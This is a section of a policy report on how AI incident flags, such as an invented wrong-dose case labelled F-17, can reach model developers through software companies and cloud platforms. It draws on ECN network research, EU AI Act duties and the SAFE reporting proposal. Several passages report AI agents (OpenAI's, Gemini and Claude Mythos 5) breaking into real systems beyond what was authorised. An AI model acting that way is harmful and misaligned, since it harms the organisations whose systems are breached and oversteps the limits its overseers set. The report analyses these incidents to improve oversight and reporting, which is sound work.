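The most important difference between incident flags and network congestion marks is what happens when one is lost. A sender slows down when a router drops a marked packet, because the loss also signals congestion. But the developer sees nothing unusual if an intermediary loses flag F-17, and repeating the flag can't help if the intermediary loses every copy.

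If marks aren't enough and congestion becomes severe, ECN routers go back to dropping packets, whether or not the senders cooperate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues doubt that this deters senders that ignore congestion, but it does limit the queue. There is no comparable automatic response when a developer ignores F-17, so the hospital has to escalate by keeping the assistant off and taking the flag to a coordinator or regulator.

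### Safety labels that travel with the answer

*Context Relay Protocol (CRP)* (Vidiniotis, May 2026) also proposes attaching safety information to AI traffic, but sends most of it in the opposite direction. It defines 58 header fields for the requests and responses between an application and a model. Headers are short labels that web software can read without opening the content. A gateway, software between the application and the model provider, checks each answer and adds labels about its quality and risk.

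These labels could be useful to the hospital. The gateway compares each answer with the documents supplied for it and can label a misstated number NUMBER_CHANGED. If the software company had supplied the discharge plan, the gateway might have detected that "every eight hours" had become "every four". It also rates each answer's risk from LOW to CRITICAL, and an application can have it withhold CRITICAL answers. If this answer had been rated CRITICAL and withheld, the patient would not have seen the wrong dose.

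The developer, however, would learn nothing from the labels, because Vidiniotis requires the gateway to remove all CRP headers before it forwards a request to the model provider. Announcing the draft on the IETF HTTP working group's mailing list, Vidiniotis (2026) wrote that the model "remains ignorant of the protocol layer". The application can't correct a label either, because only the gateway may issue safety ratings. If the gateway rated the wrong dose LOW, the application would have no header for reporting what the nurse discovered.

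CRP does have one feature that could form part of a return path. When an answer breaks the application's safety policy, the gateway must send a report to an address the application specifies. The software company could enter the developer's address, if the developer offered one. The report includes the session, the type of violation, the risk level, the time and a link to the audit record, but it has no separate field for the model version. The draft also doesn't require the recipient to acknowledge the report, so the software company wouldn't know whether to send it again.

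Like AIRP, CRP is an individual Internet-Draft, and it expires on 25 November 2026 unless Vidiniotis renews or replaces it. He said in May that two implementations were in development.

### Lessons from internet protocols

In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) examine how far the history of the internet can guide the design of AI protocols. Their main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives AI agents a standard way to use outside tools. They consider the comparison imperfect but informative. Public money paid for decades of early internet research, while companies developed agent protocols within months. But both kinds of protocol become more useful and harder to change as more people adopt them.

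Their first conclusion is that adding security later is hard. Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use them by default. Adoption grew after certificates became free, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites. MCP is spreading much faster than the early internet did, with over 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch.

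Bucknall and colleagues' argument favours adding a field for incident flags while agent protocols are still young, though they don't discuss flags or ECN. ECN shows that a later addition can work if it is compatible with old equipment. A router that doesn't support ECN still signals congestion by dropping packets, but an intermediary that doesn't support incident flags would send no substitute signal. Adding the field late would therefore leave gaps in the return path until every company had adopted it. AccECN's designers had a similar concern, and put their essential counter in existing header bits partly because equipment along the path was more likely to forward those than a new field.

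Second, two lead maintainers have final authority over MCP and are appointed for life. The foundation that oversees MCP has eight top-tier members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS, which develop models or run the platforms that host them. Each top-tier member has a seat on the foundation's governing board. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of randomly selected contributors appoints many of the leaders, although critics argue that large companies dominate its work too.

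Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP's leaders could refuse to add important functions that conflict with their employers' interests, though they don't claim that anyone is abusing this power. A field for incident flags might be one such function, since it would create work for the companies that received the flags and a record of what they knew. Bucknall and colleagues also acknowledge that concentrated control might help MCP adopt security features from the top down. The same companies could therefore add the field quickly if they wanted it, but hospitals would have little say in the decision.

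## How intermediaries strip, delay or suppress a flag

If the software company's systems delete every copy of flag F-17, the hospital can't reach the developer by resending it. The remedy depends on why the copies are being deleted. An engineer can correct a faulty setting in an hour, but that won't help if a manager is deliberately suppressing the flag. The hospital usually can't tell from outside which is happening.

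### Four failures and four versions of F-17

An intermediary strips a flag when it removes the flag, or a field in it, but forwards the surrounding traffic. It delays a flag by passing it on late, and alters one by changing what its fields mean. It suppresses a flag when it deliberately withholds a flag it knows others expect it to forward.

| Failure | What a comparison of both ends would reveal | What the intermediary knows |
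|---|---|---|
| Stripping | The API calls arrived, but the flag or a field is missing | Possibly nothing |
| Delay | The flag arrived complete but late | Perhaps that the flag is waiting |
| Alteration | The flag arrived with different words or values | That it edited the flag, though perhaps not that the meaning changed |
| Suppression | The flag is missing or late | That it has the flag and should forward it |

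Anyone with both the deployer's and the developer's copies can establish the first three. Proving suppression also requires evidence of what the intermediary's staff knew, which usually exists only inside the company. The categories can overlap, as four invented versions of F-17 show.

In one version, the flag F-17 travels as an extra field on the software company's API calls. The company's gateway forwards only fields on an approved list, and nobody has added the flag to that list, so the gateway deletes it and passes on the rest of the call. This is stripping, and nobody at the company is aware of it. Suppose the hospital then complains and an engineer finds the cause, but the company leaves the list unchanged even though it had agreed to forward flags. The deletion is now suppression, although the developer sees no difference.

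In another version, an employee removes the patient's name and date of birth before forwarding F-17. This is stripping in the literal sense, but it isn't suppression, because nobody expected the company to pass on the patient's identity. But if the employee also removes the discharge plan's instruction to take a tablet every eight hours, the developer can't see what was wrong with the answer. Replacing "wrong dosing interval" with "medication query" would alter the flag as well.

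A triage team, which sorts incoming reports, might instead decide that the patient misread the message and close F-17 as user error. If the company's rules allow the team to reject flags that don't concern the model, this is stripping through a mistaken judgement rather than suppression, because the team thought nobody expected it to forward the flag. But if the contract requires the company to forward every flag that a clinician has checked, and the team knows this, closing the case is suppression even if the team sincerely blames the patient.

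Finally, a manager holds F-17 for six weeks, until the hospital renews its contract. This is suppression if the manager knows the company should have forwarded the flag, although the developer will eventually see only a delay. If the manager leaves before the renewal and nobody else knows about F-17, the flag may never reach the developer.

### Networks that erase ECN marks

Nobody appears to have measured how often intermediaries lose AI incident flags, but network researchers have measured how often equipment erases ECN marks that it is supposed to leave alone. In what they call bleaching, a router resets the two ECN bits to zero and forwards the packet, so the data arrives without the mark.

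Researchers can often find where the marks were erased. Every packet carries a limit on how many routers it may cross, and the router where the limit runs out normally sends back an error message that contains a copy of the packet's header. The researchers send a series of marked packets with limits of one, two, three and so on, then compare the headers in successive error messages to see where the marks disappeared.

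*The State of ECN Adoption in the Internet* (Zeynali, Eminov and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study. A companion page, Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Methodology*, describes measurements from seven Amazon cloud servers across six continents to targets that included a million popular websites and a separate list of universities. The institute's results page, *Endpoint support*, reports that marks were erased in 4.3% of more than 52 million successful traces. A small number of networks caused a disproportionate share of the erasures. The 4.3% should be treated with some caution, because a chart caption on the same page gives about 10% of paths and doesn't explain the difference.

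Two earlier studies reached broadly similar rates by different methods. *A Fresh Look at ECN Traversal in the Wild* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured from homes, offices, mobile networks and cloud servers. *ECN with QUIC* (Sander, Kunze and colleagues, 2023) looked at websites that use QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, and traced the paths to sites where ECN appeared not to work.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Marks erased |
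|---|---|---|
| Zeynali and colleagues, 2026 | Over 52 million traces from Amazon's cloud | 4.3% of traces |
| Sander and colleagues, 2023 | 17.3 million websites, mainly from one site in Germany | At most 2.3% of websites |
| Lim and colleagues, 2021–22 | 534,077 paths from several kinds of network | 4.17% of paths |

These averages hide large differences between networks. Lim and colleagues' 4.17% excludes five providers that erase marks by policy. Marks were lost on every path they tested from Google's cloud, on 53.2% of paths from the US internet provider Charter, and on 2.69% of paths from Amazon's cloud. These figures are rough because the study had only a few measuring points in each network.

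They also warned that measurements from cloud servers alone would not be meaningful, because the largest cloud companies carry customers' traffic over private networks that bypass much of the public internet. That objection applies to the 2026 study, whose traces all began in Amazon's cloud. The rate for a hospital on an ordinary internet connection could therefore be much higher or much lower than 4.3%.

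The cause of the erasures is harder to establish than their location. In Sander and colleagues' study, routers belonging to one operator, Arelion, cleared the marks on the paths to 98.6% of the websites with confirmed erasures. The hosting company Server Central had about 58,300 websites that supported ECN in June 2022. Its traffic moved to a route through Arelion that December, and by April 2023 none of its websites received the marks.

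ECN's two bits share a byte with a field that sets a packet's priority, so an old router that rewrites the whole byte would erase the marks by accident. An engineer could also have configured the routers to erase them deliberately. Sander and colleagues had evidence from millions of websites but could not tell which had happened. They asked Arelion and received no answer.

Knowing which company removed a mark may not be enough to predict what happens to the next one. *Characterizing the Configuration of Starlink Queuing* (2026) found that marks sent over a satellite link from Karlstad University in Sweden disappeared inside Twelve99, Arelion's network. Marks on a path from the University of Málaga in Spain also crossed Twelve99 but survived the whole journey. A software company could likewise forward flags from one product and delete those from another, so a hospital shouldn't assume that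 its flags will get through just because another customer's did.

### Firewalls that discard error messages

Some intermediaries deliberately delete warnings without meaning to hide anything. Every internet link has a maximum packet size, called its maximum transmission unit (MTU). To find the largest packet that a whole path can carry, a sender tells routers not to split its packets. If a packet is too big for the next link, the router discards it and sends back an error message stating the size that would fit. The sender then sends smaller packets.

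Some firewalls discard these error messages, because attackers can misuse the protocol that carries them, ICMP, and administrators find it simpler to block all of it. The result is a path-MTU black hole. Suppose a sender uses packets of 1,500 bytes and one link can carry only 1,400:

1. The small packets that open the connection get through, so everything looks normal.
2. The first full-size packet reaches the narrow link, and the router discards it.
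3. The router sends an error message, which the firewall discards.
4. The sender hears nothing, resends the same 1,500 bytes and loses them again.

The user sees a page begin to load and then hang. Resending can't help until the sender tries a smaller packet, and the firewall removed the only message that would have prompted it to do so.

Office software can cause a similar problem. If the software company's mail filter silently rejects large attachments, the hospital's short enquiries will arrive, but F-17 won't if the safety officer attaches the whole conversation. The arrival of a short message is therefore weak evidence that a full report would get through.

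### HTTP's rule on unknown fields

RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, requires a web proxy (software that passes on requests and responses for others) to forward header fields that it doesn't recognise. The exceptions are fields that the Connection header lists as intended only for the next machine, and fields that an administrator has configured the proxy to block or change.

If F-17 travelled in a header, this rule would protect it from a proxy that didn't recognise incident flags. It wouldn't protect F-17 from the gateway with the approved list, because the exception covers gateways configured to block all other headers. A new safety field is most likely to be stripped in this way, since companies have good reasons to block unknown headers, which can carry attacks or reveal details of internal systems.

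A larger gap is that the rule covers only proxies. The hospital's software company isn't acting as a proxy, because its product makes its own calls to the cloud platform. Under HTTP, recipients other than proxies should ignore fields they don't recognise, so the product can drop the flag and still comply with the standard. Putting F-17 in the message body wouldn't solve this, because the product also generates the body of each new call.

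### The limit on retries

With the invented figures used earlier, three copies of F-17 give a 98% chance that at least one arrives, provided the losses are random. Now suppose that 5% of paths always remove flags and the other 95% behave as before. The share of flags that reach the developer after *n* copies is:

0.95 × (1 − 0.271ⁿ)

Here 0.271 is the chance that an ordinary path loses a single copy. As *n* grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so the result approaches but never exceeds 95%.

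| Copies sent | All losses random | 5% of paths always remove flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | Just under 95% |

The first few retries are worth sending, but after about five, almost all remaining losses are on paths where no retry will succeed. Such paths exist for Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) marks. In Lim and colleagues' tests, the South Korean mobile operator SKT erased the marks in every session that had agreed to use ECN.

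The hospital can also learn something from silence. Assume, to keep the sum simple, that the developer acknowledges every copy and that all its acknowledgements arrive. Before the hospital sends anything, there is a 5% chance that its path always removes flags. After two unanswered copies, there are two possible explanations:

- The path always removes flags: 0.05
- The path is ordinary and lost both copies: 0.95 × 0.271² ≈ 0.07

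After two unanswered attempts, the chance that the path is blocked has therefore risen from 5% to about 42% (0.05 ÷ 0.12). A third copy on the same path would arrive only about 42% of the time, compared with 69% for a first copy on a separate route. After three unanswered attempts, the chance that another copy would arrive by the old path falls to 20%. These figures support changing route after the second unanswered attempt, provided the new route avoids the intermediary that may be removing the flags.

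A triage team whose rule is to treat questions about doses as user error would also reject every copy of F-17, and its software might automatically close each new copy as a duplicate of a closed case. The hospital might get the flag past such a rule by rewording it, but only if it knew the rule existed.

### When delay amounts to loss

F-17 can help the next patient only if the developer receives it before the model gives another dangerous dose, so a long delay can harm that patient just as deleting the flag can. The hospital should therefore treat a delayed flag as lost once the harm can recur before the flag arrives.

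Suppose that the products built on the model give one dangerous dose a week on average, at random times. The chance of at least one more within *d* days is 1 − e^(−d/7), where e is about 2.718:

- One day: 13%
- One week: 63%
- Six weeks: 99.8%, with six more dangerous doses expected

The next dangerous dose would therefore almost certainly come before the manager's six-week wait ended. AWS's 30-day limit on keeping the evidence would also have passed by then.

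A late flag is still worth forwarding because it may prevent a seventh dangerous dose. Treating it as lost only means the hospital stops waiting and uses another route.

### What the dates show in the Medicare and Gemini cases

A delay can begin before anyone knows there is something to report. Time to discovery runs from the incident until someone responsible learns of it, and time to notification runs from then until that person's organisation tells those who need to know, so shortening one does not shorten the other. In two incidents from 2026, months passed between an AI model's intrusion and its public disclosure.

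| Event | Medicare portal | Gemini tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 19 June, Australian time | May |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | Late July |
| Affected organisations heard | 10 September | No date in press reports |
| Public heard | 24 September, Australian time | 18 September |

OpenAI had recorded the intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's timeline. It therefore took at most 54 days to discover the intrusion and at least another 29 to notify Australia. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had found the activity in a review it began after the July attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had notified Australia on the day it recorded the intrusion, Australia would have learned of it about a month sooner, but still seven or eight weeks after it happened.

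Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post summarising OpenAI's account, reports that the company wanted to finish investigating first but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The published evidence supports the claim that OpenAI delayed, but doesn't establish that anyone there intended to keep the information from Australia. OpenAI was also the source of the warning rather than an intermediary.

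The explanation does show how holding back a flag until the report is ready can delay a response. In August, OpenAI could have sent the portal's name, the date and a contact before the investigation was finished. The agency could then have taken the portal offline weeks earlier.

After 10 September, Services Australia became the intermediary. On 15 September its staff rated the incident's impact "low" and told the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until 19 September, nine days after the email. When a ministerial adviser asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute, its chief information security officer replied that the initial effort had gone into verification, mitigation and searching for further damage.

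Officials can want to control the timing of a public announcement and still pass the warning to everyone who has to act on it. In one of the released documents, dated 18 September, the same officer wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. This could look like suppression, but the message concerned a public announcement, and he had briefed the minister's advisers the day before.

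In May, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the security of AI systems, gave Google's Gemini model a task involving a fictional company. Gemini had internet access by mistake and entered the systems of three real companies, guessing a password in one case and using login details it had found online in the others. Irregular said it told all the affected AI companies in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

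It is unclear when Irregular first noticed the intrusions. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying The Guardian, reports that Irregular told Google after discovering that OpenAI's model had entered Hugging Face's systems. Irregular may have known about Gemini's intrusions since May and waited two months to report them, or it may have found them only when it checked its records in July and told Google almost at once. The published dates fit both accounts. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company, so the test records may have contained evidence from May onwards, but that doesn't prove anyone had read them.

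Google publicly confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. The company said it had seen no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. A Google vice president said the company had made sure the three organisations knew, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* A spokesperson said Google had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

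Google's public silence isn't suppression in the sense used here, because the warning had already reached the developer and there is no evidence that Google withheld it from anyone it was expected to tell. An earlier announcement might still have helped other companies that run similar tests.

### Redaction, triage and the minimal flag

The need to protect a patient's privacy can delay a warning, as can OpenAI's wish for a finished investigation. But the case for redaction is strong. The patient told only the hospital's assistant about a painkiller, and each technology company that stores the conversation is another that could leak it. The software company may have no right to pass on the medical record. It may also need to remove trade secrets or, if an attacker caused the failure, instructions that would let others repeat the attack.

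The details that identify a patient can also explain the fault. The right dose may depend on age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, and an unusual combination of these could identify someone in a small town. If the software company removes them all, the developer may be unable to tell whether the answer was wrong. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer, so an edited conversation may not reproduce the error. Anthropic's engineers had a related problem with their 2025 bugs, when privacy controls kept them from conversations they needed to examine.

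The hospital can avoid much of this conflict because F-17 points to the conversation instead of including it. A minimal version could keep the seven fields described earlier, add one line stating the fault ("Plan says every 8 hours; assistant said every 4"), and pass through every company without redaction.

This is enough for the developer to open a case, look for similar flags and test the model with invented patients. If those tests don't reproduce the fault, the developer can ask the hospital for the original conversation under a confidentiality agreement. The flag isn't fully anonymous, because a local reader might work out who fainted at that hospital on that day. A hospital worried about this could use a coordinator as its contact and leave out its own name.

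The hospital is best placed to redact the flag, since it knows which details are medically relevant. If it redacts before sending, the fingerprint in the developer's acknowledgement will still match the hospital's copy. If the software company later finds a name the hospital missed, it should replace the name with a note saying what it removed and why. The developer can then distinguish a redacted field from one the hospital left empty, and the hospital can see why the fingerprint no longer matches.

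Triage needs a similar compromise. The software company has good reason to filter automatic flags, but its triage team can't reliably decide that the patient misread a correct answer without seeing the discharge plan. If a clinician has checked a flag, the team could add "probably user error" as its own opinion, lower the priority and still forward the minimal version. The developer would then receive some flags that turn out to be user error, but it could compare the flags it receives with those from other products.

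## Duties and incentives to pass a flag on

The software company can forward a minimal version of F-17 without exposing the patient, but it may see no reason to do so. EU law will require some deployers to warn the company that sold them an AI system. It is much less clear that the seller must then warn the model's developer. Without such a duty, the software company's decision depends on the drawbacks and benefits of forwarding for the company.

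### The hospital's duty

Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce product safety rules). In F-17's case, the provider is the software company. If the hospital can't reach the company, the hospital takes on the provider's reporting duties under Article 73.

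The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* proposed a timetable for this in September 2025. A deployer would have 24 hours to inform the provider, and could treat the provider as unreachable if it didn't answer within 24 hours. The draft doesn't specify whether an automatic reply counts as an answer. If it does, the software company's support system could reply within a minute and the fallback would never start, even if nobody read F-17. If automatic replies don't count, the hospital might have to investigate a system whose instructions and model it can't see.

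Once the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, it must report to the authorities immediately, and at the latest within:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that is also a widespread infringement of EU law;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for any other serious incident.

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, and it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause before telling the authorities. The draft lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. Returning the assistant to its previous model version might protect the next patient but could also count as an alteration. The software company should therefore send the authorities an incomplete report straight away and then restore the previous version.

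F-17 might fall outside these rules. They apply only to high-risk systems, mainly those with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain products already covered by EU safety rules, listed in Annex I. Software that advises patients on doses may well be a medical device, which could bring it under Annex I. But Article 73(10) limits AI Act notifications about medical devices to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and leaves physical harm to medical-device law. The faint may also not be serious enough, although the draft's examples of serious harm include temporary impairment of a bodily function, which is broader than the Act's wording suggests.

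None of these duties applies yet. When the European Commission published the draft guidance, its *AI Act* (2025) notice gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, has since postponed it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The bank still describes the guidance as a draft, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version. The 24-hour limits are therefore only a proposal, and even final guidance wouldn't be legally binding.

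### From the software company to the developer

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 26(5) for the next step, from the software company to the model developer. The closest provision is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including models, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the suppliers will give the provider. That help goes from the developer to the software company, so Article 25(4) does not require the software company to pass F-17 on to the developer.

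In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Schnurr (2026) examined how these provisions would work. Schnurr notes that Article 73 requires providers to cooperate with authorities during an investigation but creates no equivalent duty among the companies that built the system. A supplier has to help only to the extent that Article 25(4) requires it.

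Article 25(4) could still bring F-17 to the developer's attention indirectly. To investigate the wrong dose, the software company may need to ask the developer what changed between model versions, and by asking, it would reveal the fault. Schnurr calls this "information pull", because the party that needs the information asks for it. He recommends that agreements allow such requests when a provider suspects a serious incident. But a company that blames the patient, or quietly goes back to the older model version, has no reason to ask the developer about the change.

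The question might not go to the developer anyway. Article 25(4) mentions only bilateral agreements, under which the software company would deal separately with every supplier. Schnurr favours passing information along the existing chain of contracts, because a provider may not know all its suppliers' suppliers. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The cloud platform would then have to help the software company, and would depend on its own contract with the developer to get answers. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely covers these exchanges further up the chain, and calls for guidance on them.

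This arrangement would be easier to run than dozens of separate agreements, but it keeps the handovers where flags get lost. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Several companies, including Microsoft, gave support or input to the CERRE series, and Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, so it would benefit from narrow duties. Schnurr takes full responsibility for his conclusions, and he makes a strong practical objection that a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify.

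Schnurr also wants suppliers to warn system providers about serious incidents in other products that use the same component. A developer could do this only if the companies selling those products had told it about the incidents.

Under Article 55, the developer itself must track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay if its model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. This may encourage developers to look for incidents, but it doesn't oblige the hospital or the software company to tell them about any. Lawyers also disagree about what the duty covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident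 Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI filed.

Commitment 9 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with Article 55. Developers that sign the Code also agree to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report serious incidents to them. This is the closest the EU's rules come to providing a route for flags to reach developers. But signing is voluntary, and the commitment applies only to developers, not to intermediaries.

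| Rule | Who informs or helps whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(5) | The deployer informs the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 73 | The system's provider informs the authorities | Yes, from the same dates |
| Article 25(4) | Suppliers, including model developers, help the system's provider | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
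| Article 55 | The developer of a model with systemic risk informs the AI Office | Yes, already |
| Commitment 9 | Signatories report to the AI Office and make it easier for others to report to them | No, the Code is voluntary |
| Draft guidance | Explains Article 73 and the deployer's duty | No |

A warning could also reach the developer through governments. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, and the AI Office could then contact the developer. But *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* doesn't describe that last step, so a hospital can't count on it.

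### Successive and parallel notice

Suppose lawmakers filled the gap by giving every company on the path 24 hours to pass a flag on. If each used its full allowance, F-17 would travel as follows:

1. The hospital informs the software company by hour 24.
2. The software company informs the cloud platform by hour 48.
3. The platform informs the developer by hour 72.

If the hospital instead notified all three companies at once, the developer would hear by hour 24. If there is one dangerous dose a week on average, as assumed earlier, the chance of another is about 35% within 72 hours and 13% within 24 hours.

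Parallel notice requires the hospital to know who the developer is, so the software company would have to include the developer's name and contact address in the contract. Each recipient might also assume that another was dealing with the problem, so the flag should list everyone who has received it. The software company can send the model version separately.

EU law already uses parallel notice for security flaws. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to two public bodies simultaneously, through one online platform. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification, with a final report later. Article 13(6) of the same law is more relevant to F-17, because it will require a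 manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. The AI Act has no such duty for models, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duty would not cover a wrong dose, because that is not a security vulnerability.

After the Medicare breach, the Australian government said it wanted AI companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, according to *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The government hopes to introduce the legislation before the end of the year. The plan doesn't cover warnings sent to developers, such as from a hospital, so these would still depend on contracts and goodwill.

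### The SAFE proposal

The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance published for comment on 4 August 2026. The alliance has more than 120 members, and contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would collect confidential reports, notify affected organisations, look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them.

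Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft's main terms. It invites model deployers, developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, with government agencies as "non-controlling observers". Members would report any incident in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
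- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a system's belief that it was in a simulation is no excuse for failing to report. This rule would have covered the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real system while reasoning that the internet was simulated.

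The draft sets several deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive's account of the draft. With four business days to report, a member that discovers an incident on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday.

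SAFE could help when an agent breaks into another company's systems, but it wouldn't cover F-17, because a wrong dose involves no unauthorised access or leaked data. Its focus on agents does fill a gap in older security channels. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, says agent failures are often unpredictable and may leave no patch to issue or vulnerability to assign a number to. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody normally publishes them.

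Membership is a larger problem. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the alliance, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026), so two important cloud intermediaries could take part. But Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members. SAFE could still contact them about an incident, but they would not have promised to report their own incidents or meet its deadlines.

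OpenAI has since set itself different deadlines in a policy announced on 16 September. It will publicly disclose incidents of unintended model behaviour within 6 business days if they are ready for disclosure, or 12 if they need a minor investigation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer. Somebody outside OpenAI is most likely to need a warning in those cases, but the policy governs public disclosure and doesn't stop OpenAI from telling a victim sooner. OpenAI called the policy a first step towards a shared standard, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

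SAFE still seems to be a draft. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page listed it as the current request for comments.

### SAFE and its aviation model

SAFE's designers modelled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for pilots and others in US aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using that system after he flew through a corner of restricted airspace near an airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to "remain clear", so he thought he had clearance to enter. The incident had no consequences, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on another day. He reported it because NASA has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in the outcome.

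*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, uses earlier research to identify seven dimensions for comparing incident reporting systems, and examines nine such systems in safety-critical industries. The table applies these dimensions to the AI Act, SAFE and the aviation system.

| Dimension | AI Act, Articles 26(5) and 73 | SAFE draft | Aviation system |
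|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Early warning and accountability | Shared learning | Shared learning |
| Who reports to whom | Deployers to providers; both to authorities | Members to SAFE and affected organisations | Pilots and others to NASA |
| Type of incident | Serious incidents in high-risk systems | Security incidents involving AI agents | Aviation safety problems |
| How far the risk has materialised | Harm has occurred | Harm or certain near misses | Mostly near misses and small failures |
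| Enforcement | Legal duty | Voluntary membership | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Reporters identify themselves | Confidential | NASA removes the reporter's identity |
| After a report | Authorities take measures within seven days | SAFE recommends controls | NASA publishes a database and bulletins |

Aviation incident reports go to an independent public body, whereas SAFE's would go to an organisation built around its own members. Accascina suggests letting public-interest institutions help define incidents and distribute lessons without seeing the confidential reports. This might make hospitals trust SAFE more, but it wouldn't ensure that the developer of a faulty model received a flag.

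### When forwarding a flag pays

Where no law requires forwarding, a company can be expected to compare costs. Let *C* be the software company's cost of forwarding F-17, including staff time and the risk of revealing a mistake of its own. Let *B* be what it gains if the developer fixes the model, *p* the chance that someone discovers a withheld flag, and *L* the penalty that would follow, in fines, damages or lost customers. The company forwards the flag when:

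*C* < *B* + *p* × *L*

With illustrative values of 100 for the cost, 20 for the benefit and 400 for the penalty:

- 100 < 20 + 400*p*
- *p* > 80 ÷ 400 = 20%

Suppose forwarding a flag costs a company 100 and brings it a benefit of 20, while withholding the flag carries a penalty of 400 if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is 40. Forwarding is then worth 60 to the company, the benefit plus the avoided penalty, which is less than the cost of 100, so it withholds the flag. At 30%, forwarding is worth 140, so the company forwards it. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody appears to have measured the real costs for AI incident flags.

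The software company is likely to gain little from forwarding a flag, because a corrected model helps everyone who uses it and most of the benefit goes to competitors and to patients at other hospitals. The company still bears the whole burden of reporting. Forwarding can therefore be clearly worthwhile for patients as a group but not for the company.

The calculation also assumes that the developer will act on the flag. If the chance of a fix is only 50%, the expected benefit falls from 20 to 10, and the chance of discovery must exceed 22.5% for passing the flag on to be worthwhile. A developer that ignores flags gives intermediaries another reason not to send them, while a signed acknowledgement that the developer has acted would encourage them to do so.

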